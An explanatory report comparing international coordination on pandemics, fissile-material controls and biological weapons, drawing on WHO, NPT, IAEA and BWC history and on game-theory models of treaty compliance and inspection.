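# Why global coordination on dangerous technologies is hard: pandemic response, fissile-material controls and synthetic biology regulation compared

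## What is being compared, and what would count as success?

For decades, states have tried to act together on reporting and containing epidemics, controlling the material that goes into nuclear bombs, and preventing the misuse of biology, with very different results. These dangers also differ in how easily they can be hidden. A government can hide an outbreak for weeks, and a made-to-order piece of DNA fits in an envelope, but enriching uranium requires a large industrial site.

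### Pathogens, fissile material and synthetic biology

A pandemic pathogen is a disease-causing microbe that spreads easily among people who have little immunity to it, until it has reached much of the world. Travellers carry the infection across borders, often before they feel ill, so when one government delays, every other country has less time to respond. *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (Patrick and Barton, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes two accidents at Soviet bioweapons sites that the Soviet government concealed. Smallpox escaped near the Kazakh town of Aralsk in 1971 and killed three people, and anthrax killed seventy in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979.

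Fissile material means highly enriched uranium, plutonium and the few other materials that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Natural uranium can't, because less than 1% of it is uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. Enrichment slowly raises that share, usually in long rows of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a chemical plant then has to separate it from the spent fuel. Patrick and Barton point out that even a government can find the infrastructure and the material hard to get. The harm crosses borders because a bomb threatens other countries, and because the amount that goes into one weapon is small enough for smugglers to move by car.

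Synthetic biology is the design and construction of genetic material, whether copied from nature or entirely new, to change what an organism does. It draws on two easily confused techniques, gene editing and DNA synthesis. Gene editing alters DNA that is already in a cell. The best-known tool, CRISPR-Cas9, finds and cuts a chosen stretch of genetic code so that a biologist can replace it, a process that takes hours. DNA synthesis makes the molecule from scratch. A customer sends a supplier a sequence as text, and the supplier builds the DNA and ships it, possibly to another country.

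These methods have already helped to treat sickle cell disease, and researchers are using them to make cows emit less methane. The same skills could make a virus more contagious or more lethal, or bring back one that no longer circulates, such as smallpox. Specialists call technology with both civilian and harmful applications "dual use". An engineered germ would cross borders as a natural one does. Estimates of how much harm it could do are guesswork. Patrick and Barton cite a Johns Hopkins University exercise in which an engineered weapon killed up to 150 million people, but the exercise explored a scenario and was not a forecast. They think it extremely unlikely that such a weapon would wipe out humanity.

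This comparison includes natural pandemics, although they are not technologies and nobody chooses to create them, mostly because no separate set of institutions is ready to respond to an engineered one. Patrick and Barton write that the World Health Organization would presumably help lead the response to any grave biological event, although its strength lies in investigating natural outbreaks. The UN Secretary-General can also call on a roster of experts and laboratories to investigate an alleged attack. By late 2024, Secretaries-General had used the roster three times over chemical weapons and never over biological ones. In the early weeks, doctors might not know whether an outbreak was natural or engineered, since the effects of a man-made pathogen can look like natural disease.

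Natural outbreaks are probably an easier test of coordination than biological attacks, because no enemy is trying to defeat the response and governments have less reason to suspect one another. An attack might conceivably frighten governments into moving faster, but the world has no experience of a large one.

### Two organisations and two treaties

The World Health Organization (WHO), founded in 1948, is the health agency of the United Nations. It had 194 member states before the United States and Argentina announced that they were leaving. Its members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27 (WHO, 2025). Its staff numbered 9,401 in January 2025 and was projected to fall to 7,283 by the end of June 2026, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Gender Parity Dips Amidst Staff Cuts*. The WHO can collect reports of outbreaks, raise a formal global alarm and advise governments. It cannot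 send investigators into a country that refuses them or punish a government that ignores its advice.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties but no staff of its own. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) promise to pursue disarmament. The treaty also promotes peaceful nuclear energy. The parties review it every five years. Their 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed text, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), but the treaty's obligations remain in force.

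The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks whether the non-nuclear states keep their promise. It had 180 member states in September 2025, each with a vote in its General Conference, and a Board of 35 states oversees its work (IAEA, 2025). Its regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, of which €171.4 million goes to nuclear verification (IAEA, *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, 2025). Inspectors carry out almost 3,000 field checks a year, but they may go only where a state's agreement with the agency allows and may not enter by force. If a state cheats, the agency can cut off its own assistance, demand the return of material and equipment it has supplied, suspend the state's rights as a member and report the matter to the UN Security Council, but none of these steps compels a determined government to let inspectors in.

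The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapon, and it forbids states to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer biological and toxin weapons. Its secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, counted 189 parties in a background document for a November 2025 conference in New York. The unit had four permanent staff when Patrick and Barton wrote, and the convention's entire budget in 2023 was $2.1 million. The IAEA spends more than eighty times as much on verification alone. The unit may collect the reports that states choose to submit, but it has no inspectors and no power to monitor anyone.

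### Why no one can compel a state

Sovereignty means that a state has final authority over its own territory and answers to no higher government. Within a country, a court can order a company to open its books and the police can make it comply. Nothing equivalent exists between countries. A treaty binds a state because that state agreed to it, normally by signing and then ratifying it, and a state that doesn't join has almost no obligations under it.

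A state can also attach conditions when it joins, and it can leave. The United States did both with the WHO. On joining in 1948, it reserved the right to withdraw on one year's notice, with that year's dues paid in full. It gave notice in January 2025 and declared itself out a year later, still owing about $260 million, according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026). Argentina followed in March 2026, and its foreign minister spoke of preserving the country's sovereignty over health policy, according to Channels TV's *Argentina Withdraws From World Health Organization* (2026). The WHO's constitution contains no withdrawal clause, and by May the organisation had confirmed neither exit. Diplomats told AFP that most members preferred to leave the American position vague, according to NDTV's *Global Health Alert*. Unlike a national tax office, the WHO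 cannot force a debtor to pay.

The WHO's funding also depends on consent. Membership fees once provided all of it. By 2020–21 they covered only 16% of the approved budget, The Sun Malaysia reports, and the organisation depended on voluntary contributions, which donors earmark for purposes they choose. Members have since raised the fees twice, by 20% each time.

The IAEA is short of money because members pay late. The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) reports that the United States and China together owe 45% of the agency's annual budget and that both have increasingly missed their due dates. In June 2026 the European Union voiced alarm that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, and noted that more than half of the members had not yet paid (EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, *Board of Governors International Atomic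 Energy Agency*, 2026). A member more than two years behind can lose its vote.

Iran shows that a state can be legally bound to accept inspections without being made to comply. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, the inspectors left and Iran's parliament suspended cooperation with the IAEA. IAEA (2025) records the response of its director general, Rafael Grossi, that Iran's inspection agreement remained binding and that a national law could not change the agency's rights. That settles the legal question, but inspectors went a year without access to the most sensitive sites and the agency could not verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to FCDO's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Those governments are parties to the dispute, and the United States took part in the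 bombing, but the agency's own reports support their account of the missing access.

The UN Security Council comes closest to an authority above states. It can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either, and those five are also the NPT's recognised nuclear powers. Nothing in the present system resembles what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top.

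### Five tests

Outbreaks, fissile material and synthetic biology have little in common physically, so a fair comparison needs criteria that apply to all three. This report uses participation, early detection, verification, enforcement and speed of adaptation.

Participation is the share of states that accept the rules and, above all, whether the states that matter most are among them. The NPT and the BWC each have nearly as many members as the UN, which has 193. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and all four have nuclear weapons. Obligations also differ among members. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards, its inspection system, in 190 states, but in the five recognised nuclear powers they covered only selected facilities, under voluntary agreements.

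The test for early detection is whether outsiders learn of a danger while they can still do something about it. With a contagious virus, they may have days. With bomb material, they have until someone turns the missing material into a weapon. A dangerous DNA order is best caught before it ships.

Verification means checking, by inspection, measurement or monitoring, that a party is doing what it promised. It overlaps with detection, which may reveal that something is wrong through a satellite or a hospital, but verification should also let an honest state prove that it is complying. Without verification, false accusations are hard to refute. When Russia accused the United States in March 2022 of running secret biological laboratories in Ukraine, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) had no inspectors to investigate the claim.

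Enforcement means penalizing a party that has broken a rule. The penalty can be military action, a lost vote, a trade restriction or a cut in supplies, as long as a government considering cheating expects to face it.

Speed of adaptation is how quickly a set of rules catches up when the danger changes. Biotechnology changes fast. The first sequencing of a human genome took thirteen years and cost $2.7 billion; by 2024, Patrick and Barton report, a laboratory could do it in under a day for $600. Treaties can be much slower to change. Do Hung Viet, who presided over the 2026 NPT conference, told delegates that the treaty's mechanics had gone some 26 years without an update.

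Doing well on one test can make it harder to do well on another. A treaty that demands little attracts nearly every government, while intrusive inspections give a wary one a reason to stay out. The BWC's limited demands may explain both its 189 parties and its four-person secretariat.

### The trouble with judging prevention

Successful prevention is hard to see. An outbreak that local doctors contain gets a few lines in a bulletin, and a bomb that a government decides not to build may leave no trace, while failures leave victims and lead to inquiries.Imply counting disasters will therefore underrate rules that work, but counting the years without one will give the rules credit for results that were due to luck.

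The BWC is the hardest of the four to score. CBW Events, which publishes reports on the convention's meetings, grants that critics have reason to call it weak, but counts it as an underlying success that biological weapons did not become widespread over the past half-century, when many commentators had feared they would. There is little doubt about that outcome, but its cause is uncertain. Patrick and Barton attribute the taboo against the weapons partly to revulsion and partly to a belief that they had little military use, since a germ can infect the attacker's own side. States may therefore have complied simply because they had to give up little.

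The timing supports that suspicion. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in 1969, three years before the convention opened for signature. The Soviet Union joined but continued its programme, and the anthrax released at Sverdlovsk four years after the convention took effect came from an illicit weapons plant. The convention therefore stopped neither of the two programmes that mattered most during the Cold War. It may still have kept smaller states from starting programmes, which would be a real achievement, but there is no way to count how many it prevented.

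Better evidence comes from governments that wanted a forbidden technology, had the means to get it, and then either stopped or got caught. Even these cases need care, because a system can succeed on one test and fail another in the same episode. In June 2025, for example, the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, which was a success for detection but did not restore the inspectors' access.

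## Why do states fail to cooperate when all of them would gain?

States keep many promises that nobody could force them to keep, so the lack of a world government can't fully explain why they fail to cooperate. International air traffic rules, for example, need little policing because a country that ignored them would endanger its own planes. With dangerous technologies, however, a government can often gain by breaking a rule that everyone else obeys.

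### The temptation to cheat

Game theorists model this situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two rival states, A and B, have agreed not to build a weapon, and each must decide whether to keep the agreement without seeing what the other does. The table shows A's payoffs, in invented units, and B's are the mirror image.

| | B keeps the agreement | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the agreement | 3 | 0 |
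| A cheats | 5 | 1 |

If state B keeps the agreement, state A gets 5 by cheating and only 3 by keeping it. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating too and 0 by keeping it. Cheating gives A more in both cases, and B reasons the same way, so both cheat and each gets 1 instead of the 3 each would have got if both had kept the agreement.

Rivals usually meet again, however, so each can punish the other. Suppose the game goes on indefinitely and both states follow the grim trigger strategy, in which each keeps the agreement until the other breaks it, then never cooperates again. Whether this threat works depends on the discount factor, d, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. A government may have a low d because it is impatient or because it doubts that it will still be in power.

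Keeping the agreement for ever is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). Cheating brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Two selfish rivals can therefore keep an agreement without a higher authority to enforce it, if each values the next round at least half as much as this one.

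That result assumes that the victim finds out after a single round. If detection takes k rounds, the cheater collects 5 in each of them before the payoff drops to 1, and the same algebra requires d to the power k to be at least 0.5. With k = 5, d must be about 0.87, and with k = 10 about 0.93. For a leader who has an 80% chance of staying in office each year and cares only about that time in office, d is 0.8. Keeping the agreement is worth 15 to this leader. Cheating is worth 9 if the other side reacts after one year but 18.4 if it reacts after five, so slower detection alone makes cheating the better choice.

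The political scientist James Fearon derives a condition of the same form in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). His lag is the time before the other state can detect the violation and respond to it. If inspectors spot a violation at once but governments then argue over it for four years, the cheater gets much the same head start as from four years of secrecy.

For weapons, these figures are probably too optimistic. In the game, discovery sends the cheater back to a payoff of 1, but a state that has finished a bomb by then may be able to deter others from punishing it. If its payoff after discovery is 2, cooperation in the five-round case requires a d of about 0.92. If it is 3, no d below 1 is high enough.

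### Total effort, best shot and weakest link

With nearly 200 states involved, a government can also leave the work to others. Safety from a pandemic is a public good, meaning that nobody can exclude a country from the benefit for failing to contribute. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that public goods differ in how contributions combine, and Scott Barrett applied the idea to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

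Some goods depend on the total effort of all countries. Limiting climate change is the usual example, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. Suppose there are ten equal countries, and every $1 that one of them spends benefits each of the ten by $0.30. The total benefit is $3, but the country that spends the dollar loses $0.70, so each waits for the others. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with more players.

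A best-shot good depends only on the most successful effort. If one country deflects an asteroid, everyone is safe. Free riding does less damage here because a rich country with enough to lose will pay for the whole project.

With a weakest-link good, everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant. As long as smallpox circulated in one country, the others had to keep vaccinating. Cooperation is in one respect easier here than in the total-effort case, because a country that expects everyone else to finish the job has good reason to finish its own part. It can still fail if a government is too poor to do its part or doesn't share the goal. Rich countries can help poor ones by paying, but money may not win over a government that doesn't share the goal. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026), a legal paper, places made-to-order DNA among weakest-link goods, because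 suppliers in one unregulated country can serve customers whom careful suppliers elsewhere would refuse.

The same danger can involve more than one kind of public good. Developing a vaccine is close to a best-shot problem, while spotting the outbreak in time depends on the weakest link.

### Hard bargaining and easy promises

Before states can keep or break an agreement, they have to settle its terms. Fearon argues that earlier theorists neglected this step, and that it changes the effect of a long time horizon. In his model, two states would each take either of two deals over no deal, but they disagree about which is better. They hold out until one gives in, and the repeated prisoner's dilemma begins only after that.

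If they don't settle at once, the average wait is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

Here x and y are the shares of the benefit that the first state gets under its better and worse deals, and c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly losses without an agreement. Both states discount the future at rate r, so a low r means a d close to 1. Suppose the first state would get 70% under one deal and 30% under the other, and each state loses 0.5 a year without an agreement. The average wait is then two and a half years at a discount rate of 10% and twelve and a half years at 2%. Caring about the future gives states more reason to keep a deal, but also more reason to fight over its terms, because they expect to live with them for longer.

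The model is a simplification, because real negotiators can usually split the difference, as Fearon acknowledges, and global talks involve some 190 governments rather than two. But it suggests why a treaty that everyone expects to be permanent might be harder to conclude than a temporary arrangement. Fearon also finds that lopsided deals are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms is more tempted to break them, unless it would suffer badly without a deal. The NPT is lopsided in this way, since it lets five states keep weapons that all the others renounce.

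Fearon's argument implies that signatures are a poor measure of a treaty's success. If governments expect that an agreement cannot be enforced, they have no reason to bargain seriously over it, and one of them may sign with no intention of complying. This seems to describe the Soviet Union's membership of the BWC.

High compliance can also mislead, because states may be obeying treaties that require little of them. In the early 1990s several scholars, whom their critics called the managerial school, found that states mostly obey their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, responded with the example of a school board member who attends concerts in two districts. One district has cut rehearsals by 75%, yet its orchestras make no more mistakes than the other's. She concludes that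 rehearsals are useless, overlooking the possibility that the orchestras that rehearse less have switched to easier music.

Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff if they had no agreement. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of endless retaliation can't sustain a cut deeper than about 37%. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal, so a more ambitious treaty needs heavier penalties.

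Cold War arms treaties give them some support. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze American and Soviet launchers for land-based missiles at about the existing level, and its successor, SALT II, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. The history of trade rules also fits. Under the old world trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made retaliation nearly automatic.

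The treaties that eliminated whole classes of missiles and reduced strategic arsenals at the end of the Cold War fit this argument less well, since they required deep cuts but had no formal penalties. Downs and colleagues discount them because the Soviet system soon disappeared. That reason is weak for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union broke up. Still, their warning applies directly to the BWC, whose members may have had little to give up.

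### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspections could earn rivals' trust and keep slow detection from destroying a deal, but governments often refuse them even when they have nothing to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that access that would expose cheating can also expose the country to attack.

Their model has one state that might arm and a rival that watches it. In each round, the rival either takes costly action, such as attacking or building up its own arms, or offers a peaceful settlement. The first state decides whether to admit monitors, and then whether to invest secretly in weapons. The investment costs money and may fail.

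An arms deal has to satisfy both the state that might arm and its rival. The first state will comply only if cheating is likely enough to be detected and lose it the rewards of the deal. The chance of detection has to be higher if the weapon would arrive quickly or shift the balance of power a lot. Sometimes the rival's spies and satellites are enough, and the two can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspectors. Otherwise the first state has to give the rival more access. But with too much access, the rival would learn enough that it would do better to attack, or to arm against the weaknesses it has found, than to keep the deal.

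Suppose that a 60% chance of detection would deter cheating, and that satellites provide 30%. Inspectors could make up the difference. But if the inspected state can safely allow only enough access to raise the chance to 50%, no arrangement will satisfy both sides, even though both would be better off without the arms race.

Coe and Vaynman show that without this conflict between transparency and security, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, a deal gives a cheater no extra head start and saves both sides the cost of arming. Their proof assumes that enough access would make cheating visible at once, which is plausible for a shipyard or an enrichment plant but less so for a germ that a small team can grow in an ordinary laboratory.

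The access inspectors need depends on which activity is banned. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production is slow and takes place at a few large plants. Weapons work is quick and small in scale. A government can pass it off as testing of conventional explosives, and inspectors might have to search many military bases to rule it out. Verifying a ban on weapons work would therefore require far more dangerous access.

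They test the theory on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because spies and newspapers could watch a battleship being built over several years. The powers never agreed to limit armies or aircraft. Factories could switch from making civilian planes to making bombers, so France insisted on inspections, while Britain feared that inspectors would discover how depleted its military stocks were. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

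Downs and colleagues report that Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced, and they cite the historian Robert Kaufman's finding that the United States missed most of Japan's violations of the naval treaties. Coe and Vaynman accept that spies could overlook excess tonnage but consider small excesses marginal. They are probably right that nobody could have hidden an extra battleship, but a fleet of oversized cruisers is more serious than "marginal" implies.

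Cold War talks on freezing nuclear arsenals failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, once satellites could count missile silos. The missiles that the INF Treaty abolished were harder to monitor because they travelled on mobile launchers. American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, until their government realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The eventual treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one production site, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

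In the third case, Iraq, Saddam Hussein suspended his weapons programmes but still obstructed inspections, because the inspections could also help the United States overthrow him.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The stakes were therefore large, but the figure doesn't show how much of that spending a safer form of inspection would have prevented. Three cases are also too few to establish how often the trade-off was decisive.

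The theory also explains which deals are possible better than it explains when governments will try for one. Vaynman (2026) examines timing in *Enemies in Agreement*, a study of about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or fewer than one a year. She argues that political upheaval inside a rival state can help bring about an agreement, because it makes other governments less sure of their assumptions about that state.

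Growing uncertainty about a rival's intentions leads states to formal agreements in two ways. States that trusted each other informally start to hedge by writing down an agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. States that expected each other to cheat become willing to risk an agreement, but only with intrusive inspections. The payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma show why the second change can happen. Suppose the discount factor, d, is 0.9 and cheating takes five rounds to detect. Compared with an arms race, an agreement with an honest rival is worth an extra 20, and one with a cheater loses about 4. A government that puts the chance of honesty at 10% expects to lose by signing. At 50% it expects to gain, even though it still has no idea which kind of rival it faces.

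Vaynman opens with the INF Treaty. In late 1986, Soviet advisers were trying to judge how Ronald Reagan's political troubles would affect American policy. In September 1987, American officials argued in Reagan's Miami hotel room about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. This fits well with the earlier explanation, since doubt gave both sides a reason to try cooperating and the limited inspections made trying safer. But governments change constantly and arms control agreements remain rare, so political upheaval can at most create an opportunity for agreement.

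### Do treaties change what states do?

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) statistically combines the results of earlier studies, much as medical researchers pool drug trials. Mathieu Poirier, one of the team, describes the search in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. The researchers found 224 relevant studies among about 24,000 records, and 82 of those studies gave enough detail for the meta-analysis, which covered 53 treaties.

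Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security showed no significant benefit. Some treaties were associated with worse outcomes, such as more child labour in the case of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Agreements among a handful of countries seemed to do better than those among hundreds, perhaps because large negotiations weaken the terms.

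In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that only one of four design features showed promise for making treaties outside trade and finance more effective. That feature was enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside these two fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

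For dangerous technologies, that conclusion goes further than the evidence. The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes the INF Treaty and the other American–Soviet agreements. Its 53 treaties come from six fields, and even if all of them had concerned security, they would amount to less than a quarter of the arms control agreements that Vaynman counts. The team intended to study health, and its published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, lists health, trade and human rights among the fields to compare, but not security. With so few cases, failure to find an effect is weak evidence that none exists, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may lack rigorous study.

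Selection bias is a deeper problem, because states choose which treaties to join. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, call this bias "very real". If only willing states join, a treaty can look effective without changing anyone's behaviour. The bias can also make treaties look useless, when governments write them for their most stubborn problems. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* adds that so few states have sought the bomb that reclassifying a handful of events can reverse a finding about the treaty's effect.

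The finding on enforcement has the same weakness. Governments that expect to break a rule will try to avoid treaties with penalties, so these treaties may attract the members most likely to comply. The finding is still consistent with the logic of the repeated game, in which detection deters no one unless punishment follows. The result on transparency covers a category broad enough to include human rights and environmental treaties, so it is weak evidence that inspections of an enrichment plant are useless. Governments also need some means of detection to know whom to punish.

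## What can the WHO do when an outbreak starts, and how did it do before COVID-19?

Responding to an epidemic is hard from the start, because the first officials to detect the danger usually work for the government that stands to lose by announcing it. The International Health Regulations (IHR), which the WHO's members revised in 2005, set out what that government must do. The revised rules took effect in June 2007. They bind 196 states, according to the WHO's overview, *International Health Regulations*, though the latest amendments, from 2024, apply to only 182.

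### From a cluster of cases to a global alarm

When a hospital reports a dozen patients with an unfamiliar pneumonia, the health ministry must ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it is likely to spread abroad, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO. It must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza.

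WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* give a government 24 hours to send the notification, counted from when officials have assessed the event, not from when the first patient falls ill. A ministry with poor information from its hospitals can therefore notify WHO weeks after an outbreak starts and still meet the deadline. A government that knowingly stays silent breaks the rules, but it faces no fine or other set penalty.

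The WHO may also act on reports from newspapers, doctors, aid groups and email lists, but it must first ask the government concerned to confirm them. The government must reply within 24 hours with whatever information it has. The regulations call this exchange "verification", but it amounts to a government's own account of its own outbreak, whereas IAEA inspectors take measurements themselves. The WHO may conceal where a report came from only if it can justify doing so. Lencucha and Bandara (2021), in *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*, warn that sources can be punished if they are named.

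The WHO then offers help, which may include a team of investigators, but the team cannot go if the government declines. When the danger is large enough, the WHO should tell other states what it knows (before the 2024 amendments, the wording was only "may"), so a government risks nothing worse than publicity at this stage.

The WHO's director-general can also issue a formal global alert by declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The declaration is meant for an extraordinary event that threatens other states and may need a coordinated response. The director-general must first consult the affected government. If they still disagree after 48 hours, a committee of outside experts advises the director-general, who then decides and can overrule the government.

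If the affected country's government agrees, the director-general can declare the emergency at once and ask the committee afterwards what to recommend. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus became the first director-general to do this in May 2026, over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, according to The Whistler's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures*.

When the WHO declares an emergency, it also issues temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them. These are not binding, and might advise the affected country to screen departing passengers or other countries to keep their borders open. A state that imposes harsher travel restrictions is supposed to have scientific grounds and explain them to the WHO, but nobody can force it to lift the restrictions, and a dispute can go to arbitration only if both sides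 agree. Lencucha and Bandara note that the declaration itself gives the WHO no new money or enforcement powers.

The 2026 Ebola outbreak shows that a declaration can achieve little by itself, even when the governments involved, here Congo and Uganda, cooperate. When WHO declared the emergency, Congo's Ituri province had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, according to TimesLIVE's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DRC, Uganda health emergency of international concern* (2026). By 17 November, Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Doctors had no approved vaccine or treatment for this species of the virus when the emergency began, and fighting in Ituri had driven more than 100,000 people from their homes.

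### Why governments hide outbreaks

In 1994 India reported plague. The outbreak killed 56 people, according to *Health Communication during SARS*, but neighbouring countries closed their borders to Indian travellers and cargo, and airlines stopped flying to India. *Socio-epidemiological determinants of 2002 plague outbreak in Himachal Pradesh, India* cites a WHO estimate that the outbreak cost India about $2 billion. The country that reports an outbreak bears such losses immediately, while most of the benefit of an early warning goes to countries the disease never reaches.

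In an example with invented numbers, a country whose government reports an outbreak early loses $2 billion in trade and tourism. Early containment saves the world $20 billion, including $1 billion for the reporting country. Reporting would leave the country $1 billion worse off, so the government keeps quiet, even though the world as a whole would have gained $18 billion.

There is also a probability p that outsiders discover the outbreak anyway, too late to contain it, and impose the same restrictions. Silence then has an expected cost of $2 billion × p, so reporting is better if p is above one half. If reporting also brings aid worth $500 million, it is better if p is above one quarter.

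*Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* argues that a government has less reason to hide an outbreak when the WHO can learn of it from unofficial sources. The evidence on aid comes from *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014), which studied meningitis reports from 54 African countries. In 1988, after an outbreak among pilgrims to Mecca, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to be vaccinated, at a price many could not afford. Governments had reason to fear that reporting meningitis would bring their citizens extra scrutiny. From 1996 a WHO-led group supplied subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic.

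Compared with the earlier trend, the share of countries reporting any meningitis fell by about 5 percentage points a year under the Saudi rule and rose by about 6 points a year once countries could get vaccine by reporting cases. Both changes were larger outside the "meningitis belt", the band of countries where the disease is common. This fits the theory, because a government outside the belt can more plausibly claim it has no cases.

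The evidence that aid encourages reporting is stronger than the evidence that the Saudi rule discouraged it. When Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles reports as a control, the rise in reporting after 1996 remained, but the fall after 1988 was only weakly significant. The vaccine programme also improved how cases were counted, which may explain part of the rise. *Concealing Disease*, an analysis of how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, also finds evidence of unwillingness to report, which better laboratories alone would not fix.

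In return for prompt reporting of outbreaks, other countries are supposed to limit what they do in response. Governments have tried to combine these two commitments since the first international sanitary conference, held in 1851 to discuss cholera. Each depends on the other, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and states break both. During the West African Ebola epidemic, over 30% of governments went against the WHO's travel recommendations, according to a count that Lencucha and Bandara cite.

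### Smallpox, the exception

The WHO's greatest success came before any of these arrangements existed. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the organisation eradicate smallpox, and its members adopted the goal the next year. The effort had little money until 1967, when the WHO began an intensified campaign under an American epidemiologist, Donald Henderson. Smallpox was then infecting an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year and killing about two million. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980, though one American and one Russian laboratory still hold the virus.

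The smallpox eradication campaign from 1967 cost about $300 million, and the countries that still had the disease paid roughly two-thirds of it. The United States no longer had smallpox but was spending about $150 million a year on protecting itself, so two years of that spending would have paid for the entire campaign. The Soviet Union, which also had to keep vaccinating against imported cases, donated more than a billion doses of vaccine.

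The United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate on smallpox eradication because neither benefited from the disease in a third country and neither had to open a military site to the other. Eradication was a weakest-link good, since it depended on the countries least able to stop the disease, but rich countries could afford to help them. The cooperation did not extend to weapons, and the accident at Aralsk showed that the Soviet government was developing smallpox as a weapon during the same years.

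Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate. It had no animal host. Its rash made patients easy to find, and they rarely infected anyone before they felt ill. One dose of a vaccine that withstood tropical heat gave years of protection, so teams could stop an outbreak by vaccinating the people around each patient instead of the whole population. Malaria, which mosquitoes carry, had none of these features, and in 1969 the WHO gave up its campaign to eradicate it.

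### SARS and advice without a mandate

SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a new coronavirus, appeared in Guangdong province in southern China in November 2002. *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* describes how the international rules at the time required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not oblige China to report SARS. Chinese officials also feared harm to trade. Lencucha and Bandara recount that a report on the outbreak reached the provincial authorities about three days late, reportedly because nobody on hand was authorized to open a document marked top secret.

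The news got out through text messages, internet posts and ProMED, an email network for disease reports. According to the Transparency Policy Project, these led the WHO to question the Chinese government, which then acknowledged the outbreak. The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March 2003 and a travel advisory three days later. In April it went further and advised people to put off non-essential trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong, then to Beijing and Toronto. The regulations did not clearly authorise it to warn travellers away from a member's territory over a new disease. Canada protested about Toronto, and the WHO withdrew that advice within a week.

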